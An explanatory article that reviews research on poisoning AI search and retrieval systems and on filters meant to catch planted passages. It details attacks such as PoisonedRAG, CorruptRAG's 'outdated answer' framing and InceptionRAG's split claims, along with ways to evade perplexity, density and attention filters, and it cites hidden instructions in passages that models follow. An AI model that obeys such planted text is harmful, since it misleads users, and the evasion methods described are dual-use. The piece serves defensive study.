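Other security companies found the same method. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes PDFs with false support numbers for Apple Pay and other payment services on 14 websites that scammers had probably hacked, including local government and university sites. A search engine's AI summary presented one of the numbers as a support contact. In December 2025, Aurascape reported false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, and on YouTube and Yelp. All three companies sell protection against such threats, but their reports fit with other evidence of harm. The OECD's *Google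 AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that people lost money after calling numbers from Google's AI answers.

These scams show that a manipulator who needs a trusted site already has a well-practised way to use one. Blocking the eight sites in the Cornell study would not have removed any of these PDFs from the university and government sites. But the scams don't show that filters on Reddit or similar sites drove the scammers to official ones. Graphika traced one of the phone numbers through nearly identical scams back to at least November 2016, long before AI answer systems existed.

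A broad allowlist would have let the false files in. OpenAI's filter treats a listed site as including its subdomains, the separate sections whose addresses end in the same name. A developer who allows a whole university therefore also allows every department's upload page, and some of the false files may have been uploaded through such pages. ZeroFox advises universities and government agencies to require logins or bot checks on their upload pages, some of which are as open to strangers as a Reddit thread.

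A much narrower rule, trusting only the company's own website, would work better for phone numbers. Perplexity seemed to apply something like it when Gizmodo tried to reproduce Aurascape's result by asking for Emirates' number. It recommended the contact details on the airline's website and warned that numbers in search results and PDFs are often spam. A single test can't show whether Perplexity had changed anything or how reliably it does this. The rule also requires a working official site, which shoppers looking for Russell & Bromley no longer had. It doesn't help with questions that a company can't be trusted to answer impartially, such as whether its product is good.

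## Can a filter recognise a poisoned passage from its text?

A passage-level filter ignores where a text comes from, so it can apply the same test to a Reddit comment, a new blog and a false phone number on a university website. Researchers have been building such filters and ways around them for several years, often in the same paper. Their results show what manipulators could do, which may differ from actual practice.

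### Strings of odd words

The first passages optimised for retrieval were easy to spot because they looked like random strings. A program picked words that brought the passage's vector close to the vectors of likely questions, whether or not the words made sense together. Zou and colleagues tested one of these early attacks on Natural Questions. The planted passages made up 99% of the retrieved set, but the system gave the manipulator's answer to only 1% of the questions, because the passages contained no claim for the model to repeat.

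Combining an odd string with a readable claim solves that problem for the manipulator, but the string still gives the passage away. For a text of n words, w₁ to wₙ, the formula for perplexity is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, based on the probability it assigns to each word given the words before it. In an invented example, a model assigns the words of "water the lawn weekly" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely words at each step. If someone adds four odd words, each with a probability of 1/4,096, the perplexity of the whole text rises to 128. A filter that rejects any text with a perplexity above 50 would remove the padded version and keep the original.

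The difference between planted text and honest documents can be large. *MIRAGE* (2025), a paper on a newer attack, compared several kinds of planted text with honest documents. It reports a median perplexity of almost 150 for text from one method that optimises individual word pieces, and about 3 for honest documents.

A long passage can hide a short odd string because perplexity is an average. If the same four odd words follow 32 ordinary ones, the whole passage has a perplexity below 9. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes cutting each passage in two and scoring each half separately. In this example, the first half would score 4 and the second about 19. The filter flags a passage if the gap between the scores, or the higher score, is unusual for clean text. This helps detect passages that join two kinds of writing, but it is much less useful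 when a passage is fluent throughout.

### Five planted passages per question

PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' 2024 attack, used fluent passages. The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each and write short texts supporting it. They planted five passages per question in stores of 2.7 million texts (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS MARCO, a set of web passages). The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the system. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

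The researchers also tested a version that used knowledge of the retriever to optimise part of each passage, which put odd words in the text. It succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of the questions, so the attacker gained nothing by including the kind of text that perplexity filters are designed to catch.

These rates come from a setting that strongly favours the attacker. For each question, the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, which filled 96% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions. The model therefore rarely had much honest text to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues controlled how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, the attack succeeded on 48% of questions with even one, 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with five. The 97% figure is thus closer to what might happen in a data void than on a subject with many honest pages.

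Zou and colleagues then tried four defences:

- **Perplexity:** A threshold that caught most of the planted passages also removed a large share of the honest ones.
- **Rewording the question before the search:** This made the planted passages a slightly worse match. The success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.
- **Removing duplicates:** This had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded every passage differently and the filter removed only exact copies.
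- **Retrieving 50 passages instead of five:** This left poisoned passages as only about a tenth of the set. Success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

Wider retrieval worked best, but it requires the model to process ten times as much text, and the attack regained effectiveness when the attacker planted more passages. Wider retrieval also dilutes poisoned text without identifying any of it.

The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it seems. Zou and colleagues say only that their scores came from a tokeniser. A tokeniser splits text into pieces but assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear what they measured. *ADMIT* (2025), which describes an attack on automated fact-checkers, names the same tokeniser and reports an AUROC of 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

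But other tests support the conclusion that perplexity fails on fluent text. *MIRAGE* calculated perplexity with a real language model and found that its own fluent passages had about the same median score as honest documents. Mohanty and colleagues report that perplexity does worse than chance on passages written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that planted text was more fluent than honest Reddit comments.

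### Readable text that passes two filters

Some attacks try to get past the filter by lowering perplexity directly. *Confundo* (2026) describes one that uses the filter's formula to reward a text generator for writing passages with low perplexity.

Text can have low perplexity and still be strange. A passage that repeats a brand name in every phrase becomes predictable, because after several repetitions a language model assigns a high probability to the next one. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) built a second filter to catch such text. They asked GPT-4o to rate each passage's readability from 0 to 5 and rejected anything below 2. This filter wrongly rejected about 3% of MS MARCO documents. They also rejected anything with perplexity above the 99th percentile of real documents.

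The researchers tested both filters against an older method, BEAST, which optimises for low perplexity, and against their own method, adversarial decoding. As it writes, adversarial decoding also favours wording that a small, freely available language model rates as readable. It never uses GPT-4o, so hiding the filter's use of that model from attackers would not have stopped it.

| Planted text | Caught by perplexity filter | Caught by readability filter |
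|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 40% | 82% |
| Adversarial decoding | 13% | 0% |

Making the planted text readable made the attack slightly less effective. With one retriever, the readable text reached the top five results for 46% of questions, compared with 53% for BEAST. With another, the rates were almost equal, at 23.5% and 24%. The readability filter would therefore force an attacker to give up the older method, but it would not make the attack much less effective.

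These passages were meant to be retrieved for many questions about a subject, such as a games console, whereas each PoisonedRAG passage targeted one question. When a passage reached the model, it produced the desired praise or criticism in 66–88% of cases, depending on the model. But the passages included an instruction to praise or criticise the subject, so this result partly measures how often models follow hidden instructions.

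A second test added readable text to existing misinformation articles to make them easier to retrieve. The share of questions for which an article reached the top five results rose from 4.5% to 33.5% with one retriever, and from about 17% to 34–43% with two others. The test measured only retrieval, not whether the articles influenced the model's answers.

### One passage that calls the truth outdated

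PoisonedRAG did best when its passages outnumbered the honest ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one passage per question. The passage describes the true answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest information. This gives the model a reason to discount the honest passages, however many there are. The researchers believe the attack works because language models tend to favour recent information.

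When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, CorruptRAG succeeded on 97 of 100 questions from Natural Questions, compared with 69 for a single PoisonedRAG passage. Retrieving up to 30 passages made little difference to CorruptRAG, although retrieving more passages had been the best of the defences against PoisonedRAG.

The researchers tested four defences and compared CorruptRAG with either a single PoisonedRAG passage or a hidden instruction. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions before and after each defence.

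| Defence | CorruptRAG | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 97% → 91% | PoisonedRAG: 69% → 65% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions | 94% → 94% | Hidden instruction: 78% → 63% |
| Having a language model screen each passage for instructions | 97% → 94% | Hidden instruction: 85% → 6% |
| Adding five correct passages and retrieving ten | 97% → 80% | PoisonedRAG: 69% → 14% |

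Screening caught 95% of the hidden instructions, but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages in one collection and none in the other two. The screening model was set up to detect explicit instructions, and a claim that an answer is outdated is not an instruction. The same screening might have caught the adversarial decoding passages that contained instructions about what to praise.

The results also suggest that screening wrongly flagged about 20% of honest passages in the CorruptRAG test, compared with 1% in the hidden-instruction test. The honest passages should have been nearly the same in both, so the 20% figure may be a calculation error.

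A filter that instead looked for claims that other sources are out of date would also flag many true and useful ones, for example when a company has moved or a doctor's advice has changed. The attack also still succeeded on at least 90% of questions in every collection when the researchers removed any one of four telltale words from the passages.

Adding correct passages helped most, but the researchers had to know the right answer to every question in advance. A company that knew which questions manipulators would target, and the correct answers, could simply give those answers. A real company would usually have less help, which makes the 80% that remained more worrying.

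Asking a language model to look for poisoned text in general may not be enough either. *MIRAGE* used GPT-4o mini to classify documents as poisoned or harmless, but the model labelled planted passages harmless when they were written in the style of genuine documents. This classifier and the CorruptRAG screen both used small, older models, so a current model might do better.

### Counting words from the question and answer

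A short passage written to answer one question tends to be full of words from that question and its answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used this as the signal for a filter called FilterRAG. A small language model first answers the question using one retrieved passage. The filter then finds words in the passage that are similar in meaning to words in the question or that answer, and calculates

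density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

If a planted passage has 20 different words and matching words occur eight times, its density is 0.4. An honest paragraph with 80 different words and eight matches has a density of 0.1. FilterRAG removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more, so it would remove the first and keep the second.

In tests with GPT-4, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82–90% to 3–9%, depending on the collection. GPT-4 gave the attacker's wrong answers 2–9% of the time even when no passages were poisoned, so the filter removed almost all of the attack's effect. With the filter, the system answered 82–87% of questions correctly, compared with 83–91% without any poisoning. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with perplexity and other measures in a trained classifier, and it performed similarly or slightly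 better.

The threshold matters a great deal, as the results on MS MARCO show:

| Density threshold | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removes too many honest passages, and at 0.3 or above it lets through too many poisoned ones. Someone setting up the filter for a new collection would need examples of both kinds to choose a good threshold.

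The test conditions also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The filter always received two poisoned and two honest passages and kept up to two. In an ordinary collection, nearly all passages are honest, so false positives would matter much more. ML-FilterRAG learned from passages that GPT-4o had written to imitate the PoisonedRAG attack, using the same questions as the test, so it may have learned to recognise that attack in particular. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other attacks.

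An adaptive attacker can lower a passage's density in several ways. The most obvious is to use synonyms. When the filter counted only exact word matches, the attack success rate on MS MARCO rose from 9% to 26%. Matching words by meaning prevents much of this evasion. But the density formula divides by the number of different words, so a longer and more varied passage scores lower even if it makes the same false claim. Splitting the claim across several passages can also defeat FilterRAG.

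FilterRAG could also catch honest writers, because it treats text that repeats a question and answers it directly as suspicious. The question-and-answer blocks that GEO companies recommend do this with a customer's question.

### The subject of the document store

A word that is suspicious in one collection may be ordinary in another. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted documents about computer security in two collections, a set of Wikipedia articles and a forum for security professionals. The documents came in pairs, one seemingly harmless and one containing dangerous advice. Thornton then compared detection methods by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

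| What the method looks for | F1 on Wikipedia | F1 on the security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual words | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Difference from the average document | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Documents that often appear together in results | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| Documents retrieved mainly for sensitive questions | 0.63 | 0.17 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common among security professionals, so the planted documents were hard to distinguish from the forum's other posts. Similarly, a manipulator promoting a weedkiller would use the same words as anyone else writing about lawns. The most successful method used a document's retrieval history instead of its text, but it requires a list of sensitive questions and enough searches to reveal a pattern.

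Thornton calls these detection results exploratory, and they are not entirely consistent. In another set of figures, the search for unusual words found two-thirds of the planted forum documents with about 68 false alarms, which would give an F1 score of at least 0.05, not 0.01. The difference between the two collections is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

Perplexity also varies by subject. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) calculated it for planted and honest passages in three collections. The AUROC was 0.76 on HotpotQA but only 0.55, close to chance, on Natural Questions, where honest passages ranged from very predictable to very odd. In a collection of financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the honest ones, so a standard filter missed all of them. A filter tested on Wikipedia may therefore not work on a company's own documents.

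Thornton's main experiment tested a different defence, which changed how the system searched for documents. When the system compared only vectors, 19 of 50 attacks got both planted documents into the top five results. When it also matched keywords, none did, because the attacker had optimised the text only for vectors. Thornton then simulated an attacker who optimised for vectors and keywords, and the system retrieved both documents in all 25 trials.

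Thornton concludes that the combined search still makes attacks considerably harder, but the figures don't clearly support this. Thornton counted an attack as fully successful only if its documents also stayed out of most results for harmless questions. By that measure, 6% of the original attacks succeeded without the defence, while 20–44% of the adapted attacks succeeded with it. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the adapted attacks were tested on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of nearly 68,000, which probably made retrieval easier. Even so, the defence's perfect result against the original attack is weak evidence of how it would do against someone who knew about it.

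### False claims in an honest style

Perplexity, readability and word density measure how a passage is written. As Mohanty and colleagues point out, falsity may be the only thing wrong with a fluent planted passage, and no surface statistic measures it. Suppose two lawn-care guides are identical except that one recommends treating weeds in April and the other in August. Their scores will be almost the same, so a filter that uses them will usually keep both guides or remove both, even if following one of them would ruin the lawn.

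A language model used as a filter has an advantage over these statistics, because it may know which month is correct. But a model that knows the answer may still not rely on it. CorruptRAG succeeded on 85–89% of the Natural Questions items with GPT-4o, which probably knew many of the answers already. A model asked directly whether a passage is true might be harder to fool than one that is using the passage to write an answer.

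Even then, the model's knowledge would be least useful for new products and recent events, which are among the main reasons to search the web. A filter that rejected every claim outside that knowledge would also remove genuine news. To judge an unfamiliar claim, the filter needs information from outside the passage.

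## Can a filter catch passages that have too much influence on the answer?

A filter can also look at how the model uses a passage. Suppose nine of ten retrieved lawn-care guides recommend treating weeds in April, one recommends August, and the model answers August. The August guide has outweighed the other nine. A filter that could measure this imbalance might remove that guide without using any information about weeds.

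### From attention to a score

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) built the Attention-Variance Filter on this idea in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They argue that a few poisoned passages can outweigh many clean ones only by influencing the answer unusually strongly, and that this influence should leave a trace inside the model.

Choudhary and colleagues look for that trace in the model's attention. As a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives a weight to every earlier token, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to calculating the next one. They use attention as a proxy for influence because the model computes it anyway, but they don't claim that the weights show what caused an answer.

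In one example, the question was how many of the six central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família were complete. The right answer was five, but a planted passage said three. A few tokens in that passage, including the "3", received more attention than many of the genuine passages did in total.

To turn this into a score, the filter averages the model's attention weights into one table, A, where A(i, j) is the weight that token i of the answer gave to token j of the input. The score of a passage p is

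score(p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

Here i runs over the tokens of the answer and j over the tokens of the passage. One version of the filter counts every token in the passage. Two others count only the five or ten tokens with the most attention, so that a passage can't score higher just by being long. The normalised passage attention score is the passage's share of the total, as a percentage:

share(p) = 100 × score(p) / (sum of the scores of all retrieved passages)

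With ten passages, the average share is always 10%. The filter measures how unequal the shares are by their variance, the average squared distance from 10%.

### The removal loop

The filter first reorders the passages by score, because models tend to give extra attention to text near the end of the prompt. It then calculates the variance. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and recalculates the variance for the rest. It stops when the variance is no longer above the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the defender expects to be poisoned. If the defender expects 10% of the passages to be poisoned, the filter can remove only one in ten.

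Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2. They measured the variance for clean sets of passages about recent news, then took the mean plus one standard deviation.

In an invented example, one passage gets 37% of the attention and the other nine get 7% each. The variance is (27² + 9 × 3²)/10 = 81, which is high enough for the filter to remove that passage. Now suppose two passages get 19% each and the other eight get 7.75%. The two passages together have slightly more influence than the single one had, but the variance is (2 × 9² + 8 × 2.25²)/10 = 20.25, which is too low for the filter to remove anything.

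By the same arithmetic, if the remaining attention is spread evenly, one passage can take about 25% of the total before it crosses the threshold. Two equal passages can take 40% between them, and three can take 53%.

### One poisoned passage in ten

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter with five language models on 100 questions from each of several collections. In the main tests, the system retrieved ten passages from Google Search, one of which was poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate reached 88.2% in the worst case. With the filter, it averaged between 5% and 7%, depending on the collection.

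Those averages use whichever version of the filter worked best in each test, which a real defender wouldn't know in advance. If the defender always uses the version that counts every token, the averages are 6.7–7.5%, so the choice makes little difference overall.

The 88.2% figure is less representative because it comes from hidden instructions given to one older model, Llama 2. Planted false claims, here passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, were much less effective when only one passage in ten was poisoned. The table shows success rates before and after filtering with the every-token version, averaged over the five models.

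| Questions | Planted false claim | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 22% → 8% | 26% → 7% |
| Recent news, open answer | 23% → 8% | 42% → 6% |
| Natural Questions | 8% → 4% | 37% → 10% |

CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the true answer as outdated, was harder to stop. With Llama 2 on open news questions, the every-token version of the filter cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 39%, while the five-token version cut it to 15%. On multiple-choice questions the every-token version did better, with a success rate of 19% against 40% for the five-token version. A defender who used only one version could therefore have the weaker protection for some types of question.

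A much cruder rule did about as well as the attention filter against PoisonedRAG. Choudhary and colleagues had a ranking model rate each passage's relevance to the question, then deleted the most relevant one. On the three models where they tried this, PoisonedRAG succeeded about 7% of the time under either defence. Much of what the attention filter catches may therefore be text written to match one question. But the crude rule deletes a passage from every set, poisoned or not, and it did worse against another attack.

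The attention filter was also weaker when the passages came from Wikipedia instead of Google. Attacks got through about 15% of the time on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Models answered fewer of these questions correctly even without an attack, so the honest passages may have supported the right answer less strongly.

### What the filter costs honest answers

The main rival in these tests was Certified Robust RAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers by their keywords or during the writing of the final text. All these defences cost some accuracy when nobody is attacking:

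| Correct answers without an attack | No defence | Attention filter | Certified, keywords | Certified, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 61% | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Recent news, open answer | 66% | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| Natural Questions | 60% | 56% | 54% | 49% |

These are averages over the five models, except that the decoding column leaves out GPT-4o. The attention filter lowers accuracy by about four or five percentage points, less than either certified defence does. But slightly fewer attacks succeeded against the keyword defence on average. Running the attention filter first and the keyword defence second cut attack success to about 1%, with accuracy closer to the keyword defence's than to the attention filter's.

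The filter removed a passage from 24% of clean sets. Each set had ten passages and the filter could remove only one, so it removed about 2.4% of honest passages. But it always removes the passage that gets the most attention, which may be the most useful one in the set.

### Evening out the attention

Choudhary and colleagues then acted as adaptive attackers. Starting from PoisonedRAG passages, they used automated search to find wording that made the attention shares more equal while keeping the false answer likely. Across two models, three collections and two search methods, this succeeded on 22% of questions on average and up to 35%.

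Each of these rates comes from only 20 questions, so one question changes a rate by five percentage points. The researchers also favoured questions on which earlier attacks had worked without a filter, so the unfiltered success rate for this sample was probably close to 100%. The filter still stopped most of the adapted attacks.

The search took up to five hours per question on a high-end graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as PoisonedRAG takes. It also required access to the model's internals and to the exact legitimate passages that the system would retrieve. Choudhary and colleagues therefore describe the attack as an extreme limit rather than a practical threat.

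But some attacks achieved more than 35% against the filter. CorruptRAG reached 39% without adaptation in the test described above, and hidden instructions reached 46% with Llama 2 and Wikipedia passages. The high effort also applies to only one way of adapting, which was to keep the whole claim in one passage and search for better wording.

### Four assumptions

Choudhary and colleagues say that the filter is reliable only under four conditions:

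- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.
- The honest passages agree on the right answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The defender can read the model's attention weights, or those of another model used as a stand-in.
- The attack tries to change the content of the answer, using passages with words that state or strongly imply the false one.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so the researchers used those of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the filter worked about as well as it did elsewhere.

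The second condition is the most restrictive for an AI answer system. In a data void, the right answer may appear on only one honest page. That page would then draw unusual attention, and the filter could delete it and keep the poisoned ones. Many commercial questions also have no agreed answer. Honest reviewers disagree about the best weedkiller, so a review that influences the answer more than the others isn't necessarily suspicious.

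### A false claim in two halves

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found another way past the filter, by splitting the false claim between two passages. One gives the false answer for a similar subject, and the other states that the relevant fact is the same for both subjects. In the paper's example, the question is which country won the 2018 World Cup. One passage names the wrong country as the winner of a different tournament, and the other states that both tournaments had the same winner. Neither passage alone gives a false answer to the question, but a model that reads both can deduce one.

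The researchers planted both passages in sets of ten and compared InceptionRAG with three older attacks that also used two passages each. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Filter | What it removes | InceptionRAG | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 88.0% | 55.3% |
| Attention-Variance Filter | Passages with unusual attention | 72.3% | 16.7% |
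| MIS | Passages that contradict the largest consistent group | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| RAGForensics | Passages that a language model judges harmful | 48.0% | 9.6% |
| FilterRAG | Passages dense with words from the question | 40.6% | 23.3% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 28.9% | 20.1% |

On this collection, the attention filter did the least to stop InceptionRAG. RAGDefender did the most, perhaps because the two halves discuss the same pair of subjects and so resemble each other.

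The gap between 72.3% and 16.7% is the largest for this filter in the study. On HotpotQA, InceptionRAG succeeded 75% of the time against the attention filter, but PoisonedRAG also succeeded 49% of the time. FilterRAG was an exception to the general pattern on HotpotQA, because InceptionRAG succeeded 15% of the time against it and an older attack succeeded 32% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by saying that the split evens out the model's attention, as when two passages get 19% each. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they report success rates and not attention scores. Gemini's attention weights aren't public, so the filter presumably used another model's.

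The attack doesn't clearly fall outside the filter's stated limits. Only two passages in ten were poisoned, and one of them contained the false answer word for word. In some cases, the honest passages may not have agreed with each other enough for the filter to work, but otherwise the attack targets the filter's assumption that influence is concentrated in one passage.

### Retries and added assertions

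Splitting the claim accounts for only part of InceptionRAG's success. With no filter, the two halves alone worked on 42% of Natural Questions items. The full attack also adds to each passage a claim that a statement is authoritative, or an instruction to treat the two subjects as the same. When every question got the same additions, success was 50%. It rose to 88% only when the attacker could try other wordings on the questions that had failed, up to 25 attempts in all.

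The attempts against the attention filter included combinations chosen to get past it. The paper describes no such retries for the older attacks. The comparison is therefore between an adaptive attack and static ones, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from splitting the claim.

The added text also makes the passages more suspicious than the two halves alone. Some of it resembles a hidden instruction, the kind of text that screening caught in the CorruptRAG tests. But InceptionRAG still succeeded 48% of the time against RAGForensics, which has a language model inspect every passage.

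The attack takes much less effort than the search that Choudhary and colleagues ran. Averaged over 100 target questions, it took about 42 queries to the answer system per question, and the attacker needed no access to the model's internals. The attacker also didn't have to publish each draft and wait for a crawler, because the tests put the two passages straight into the query. This shortcut works only if the system treats text in a user's message much as it treats retrieved text.

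On the live web, the attacker also has to get both halves retrieved. In the laboratory, both were retrieved at least 95% of the time because each passage repeated the question. If two real web pages each had an independent 60% chance of being retrieved, both would be retrieved only 36% of the time. A filter that blocked either page would also prevent the deduction.

A manipulator can reduce this dependence by spreading a claim across several documents. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, planted five mostly ordinary documents per question, each giving a little support to the same false answer. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack success rate by about 8 percentage points on average, because more of the planted documents were retrieved together. Retrieving 50 passages had been the best defence against PoisonedRAG, but wider retrieval may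 help a manipulator whose claim needs several documents.

Pereira and colleagues also found that these documents looked much less suspicious individually than directly poisoned ones. They measured this with their own scoring system, which gives the most points for stating the false answer outright. The attack largely avoids doing that, so a low score is unsurprising. They did not test the attack against the attention filter.

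### Better reasoning and separate reading

InceptionRAG worked better on larger models. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 46% with Llama 2 7B, a small model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning ability, since a weaker model may fail to connect the two passages.

The explanation makes sense for this attack, but the models differ in age, training and developer as well as size. GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, was 80% vulnerable, nearly as much as Gemini. A still stronger model might also recognize that an odd comparison between two subjects is a poor reason to reject several direct statements.

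Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called HODOR, which stops the model from combining passages. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system takes the majority answer. If a manipulator splits a claim across two passages, neither half is enough to produce the false answer alone. HODOR reduced the attack success rate across the models and collections tested.

It also markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. The certified defences had the same problem because they also process each passage separately. When Choudhary and colleagues tested them on HotpotQA, every individual passage produced some form of "I don't know". An AI company could process passages separately only for questions that one page can answer, but it would first have to identify those questions reliably.

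HODOR also gives a manipulator a reason to go back to putting whole false claims in single passages. Each claim would then need to appear in enough passages to win the vote, which may be harder than getting two halves retrieved.

### Reading the model's activations

Defenders can use internal signals other than attention. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. It records the activations at the last token before the answer and trains a classifier on them to tell poisoned answers from correct ones.

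RevPRAG caught 97–99.9% of poisoned answers across five models and three collections. It wrongly flagged about 2% of correct answers on average, though the rate reached 7% in one test. If attacks are rare, a 2% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

The training data contained correct answers from accurate passages and false answers from poisoned ones. It included no ordinary mistakes, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell right answers from wrong ones, which could be useful but isn't the same as detecting manipulation.

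RevPRAG flags the whole answer without identifying the passage responsible, so the system would have to withhold the answer or try again with other sources. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it suits companies that run their own models. Tan and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They acknowledge that publishing their code could lead to adaptive attacks, and suggest adding more signals in response.

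### Is the trade-off between stealth and effect fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a filter can catch passages with too much influence, because an attack can't change an answer without having an unusual influence on it. For the poisoned passages as a group, this is almost true by definition: if removing them would restore the honest answer, their influence was decisive. But a filter must also be able to measure that influence with a reasonable amount of computation, and such influence must be rare among honest passages. Neither condition follows from the argument. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make the trace of this influence too hard to compute.

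InceptionRAG often passes a filter based on attention, but a direct test of influence might catch it. Its false deduction needs both halves, so deleting either one should restore the honest answer. A filter could delete each of the ten passages in turn and check whether the answer changes, which would require generating ten extra answers.

An attacker could then plant two copies of each half, so that deleting any one passage would leave both halves in place, and the filter would have to test all 45 pairs. But the attacker would now need four of the ten places, which is harder to achieve and may be easier for other filters to notice. Evading the filter therefore does involve a trade-off, but the attacker has to plant more pages and doesn't necessarily have to accept a weaker effect.

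Deletion tests would also flag honest sources. An answer that combines facts from two documents depends on both, and a company's own website may be the only page with its current phone number. Finer measurements of influence can't solve this problem alone. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) traces an answer to particular tokens in the retrieved documents, but a true statement can influence an answer as much as a false one.

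In the experiments, stealthier attacks weren't always less effective. Without any filter, the two plain halves of an InceptionRAG claim did worse than PoisonedRAG's complete claims on HotpotQA (66% against 76%) and MS MARCO (40% against 51%), but better on Natural Questions (42% against 32%).

How much influence an attack needs also depends on how strongly the honest passages support a different answer. If nine guides agree on April, it is hard to change the answer without being noticed. But when honest reviews of two weedkillers are evenly split, one extra favourable page may tip the recommendation without standing out from the rest.

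## Does checking sources against each other hold up?

If nine lawn-care guides recommend treating weeds in April and one recommends August, a filter can go with the nine without measuring the model's attention to each guide. Tran and colleagues say such filters usually rest on the assumption that planted passages match the question well but conflict with the other evidence. But agreement can come from honest pages describing the same facts or from one person writing several planted pages. Some defences therefore discard passages that are too alike, while others keep the passages that agree.

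### Discarding the group that looks too alike

RAGDefender, a filter that Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) describe in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned and then tries to identify them. For questions that a single page can answer, it splits the passages into two groups by the similarity of their vectors and picks out the five most important words across all the passages. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it treats the larger group as poisoned. Otherwise, it treats the smaller group as poisoned.

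The filter uses the size of the suspicious group as its estimate, N. It then lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages and scores each passage by how often it appears in those pairs and how similar the pairs are. Finally, it removes the N passages with the highest scores.

In slides about the method, Kim and colleagues use four passages about the capital of France. Three name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital, and the fourth calls Paris the heart of France. The top words in this example are "capital", "France" and "city". Each false passage contains at least two of these words, while the accurate one contains only "France", so the filter estimates that three passages are poisoned. The false passages also resemble each other more than they resemble the accurate one, so the filter removes them and keeps the one about Paris.

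This works partly because the honest passage never uses the word "capital". If three honest passages called Paris the capital city of France and one planted passage said it was Marseille, the rule could remove the three honest ones and keep the false one. The rule also always splits the set in two, so it removes at least one passage even when all are honest.

This rarely did harm in Kim and colleagues' tests. Without an attack, accuracy fell by at most 2%, and the filter kept the passage containing the answer 97% of the time. But for these questions, each set had only one honest passage with the answer, and the other honest passages were loosely related to the subject. On MS MARCO, the planted passages averaged 0.98 in similarity, compared with 0.31 for the honest ones. Honest pages on a well-covered subject would probably be much more alike.

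Under these conditions, the filter cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 89% to 2% when Gemini wrote the answers and there were four poisoned passages for every honest one. But with BlendedRAG, a different retrieval design, attacks still succeeded 62% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues also found the filter's performance inconsistent when the system retrieved more than ten passages.

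Kim and colleagues then tried to evade their own filter by using synonyms and varied sentence structure to make the planted passages less alike. These attacks succeeded 8–15% of the time, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. InceptionRAG's split claims got past the filter more often.

TrustRAG also looks for suspicious patterns in the passages' meaning, but adds a second stage that draws on the language model's own knowledge. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *PRA-RAG*, using eight retrieved passages and a corruption share of 20%. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG cut attack success from 46% to 3% with Mistral-7B and from 45% to 6% with Vicuna-7B, both small open models.

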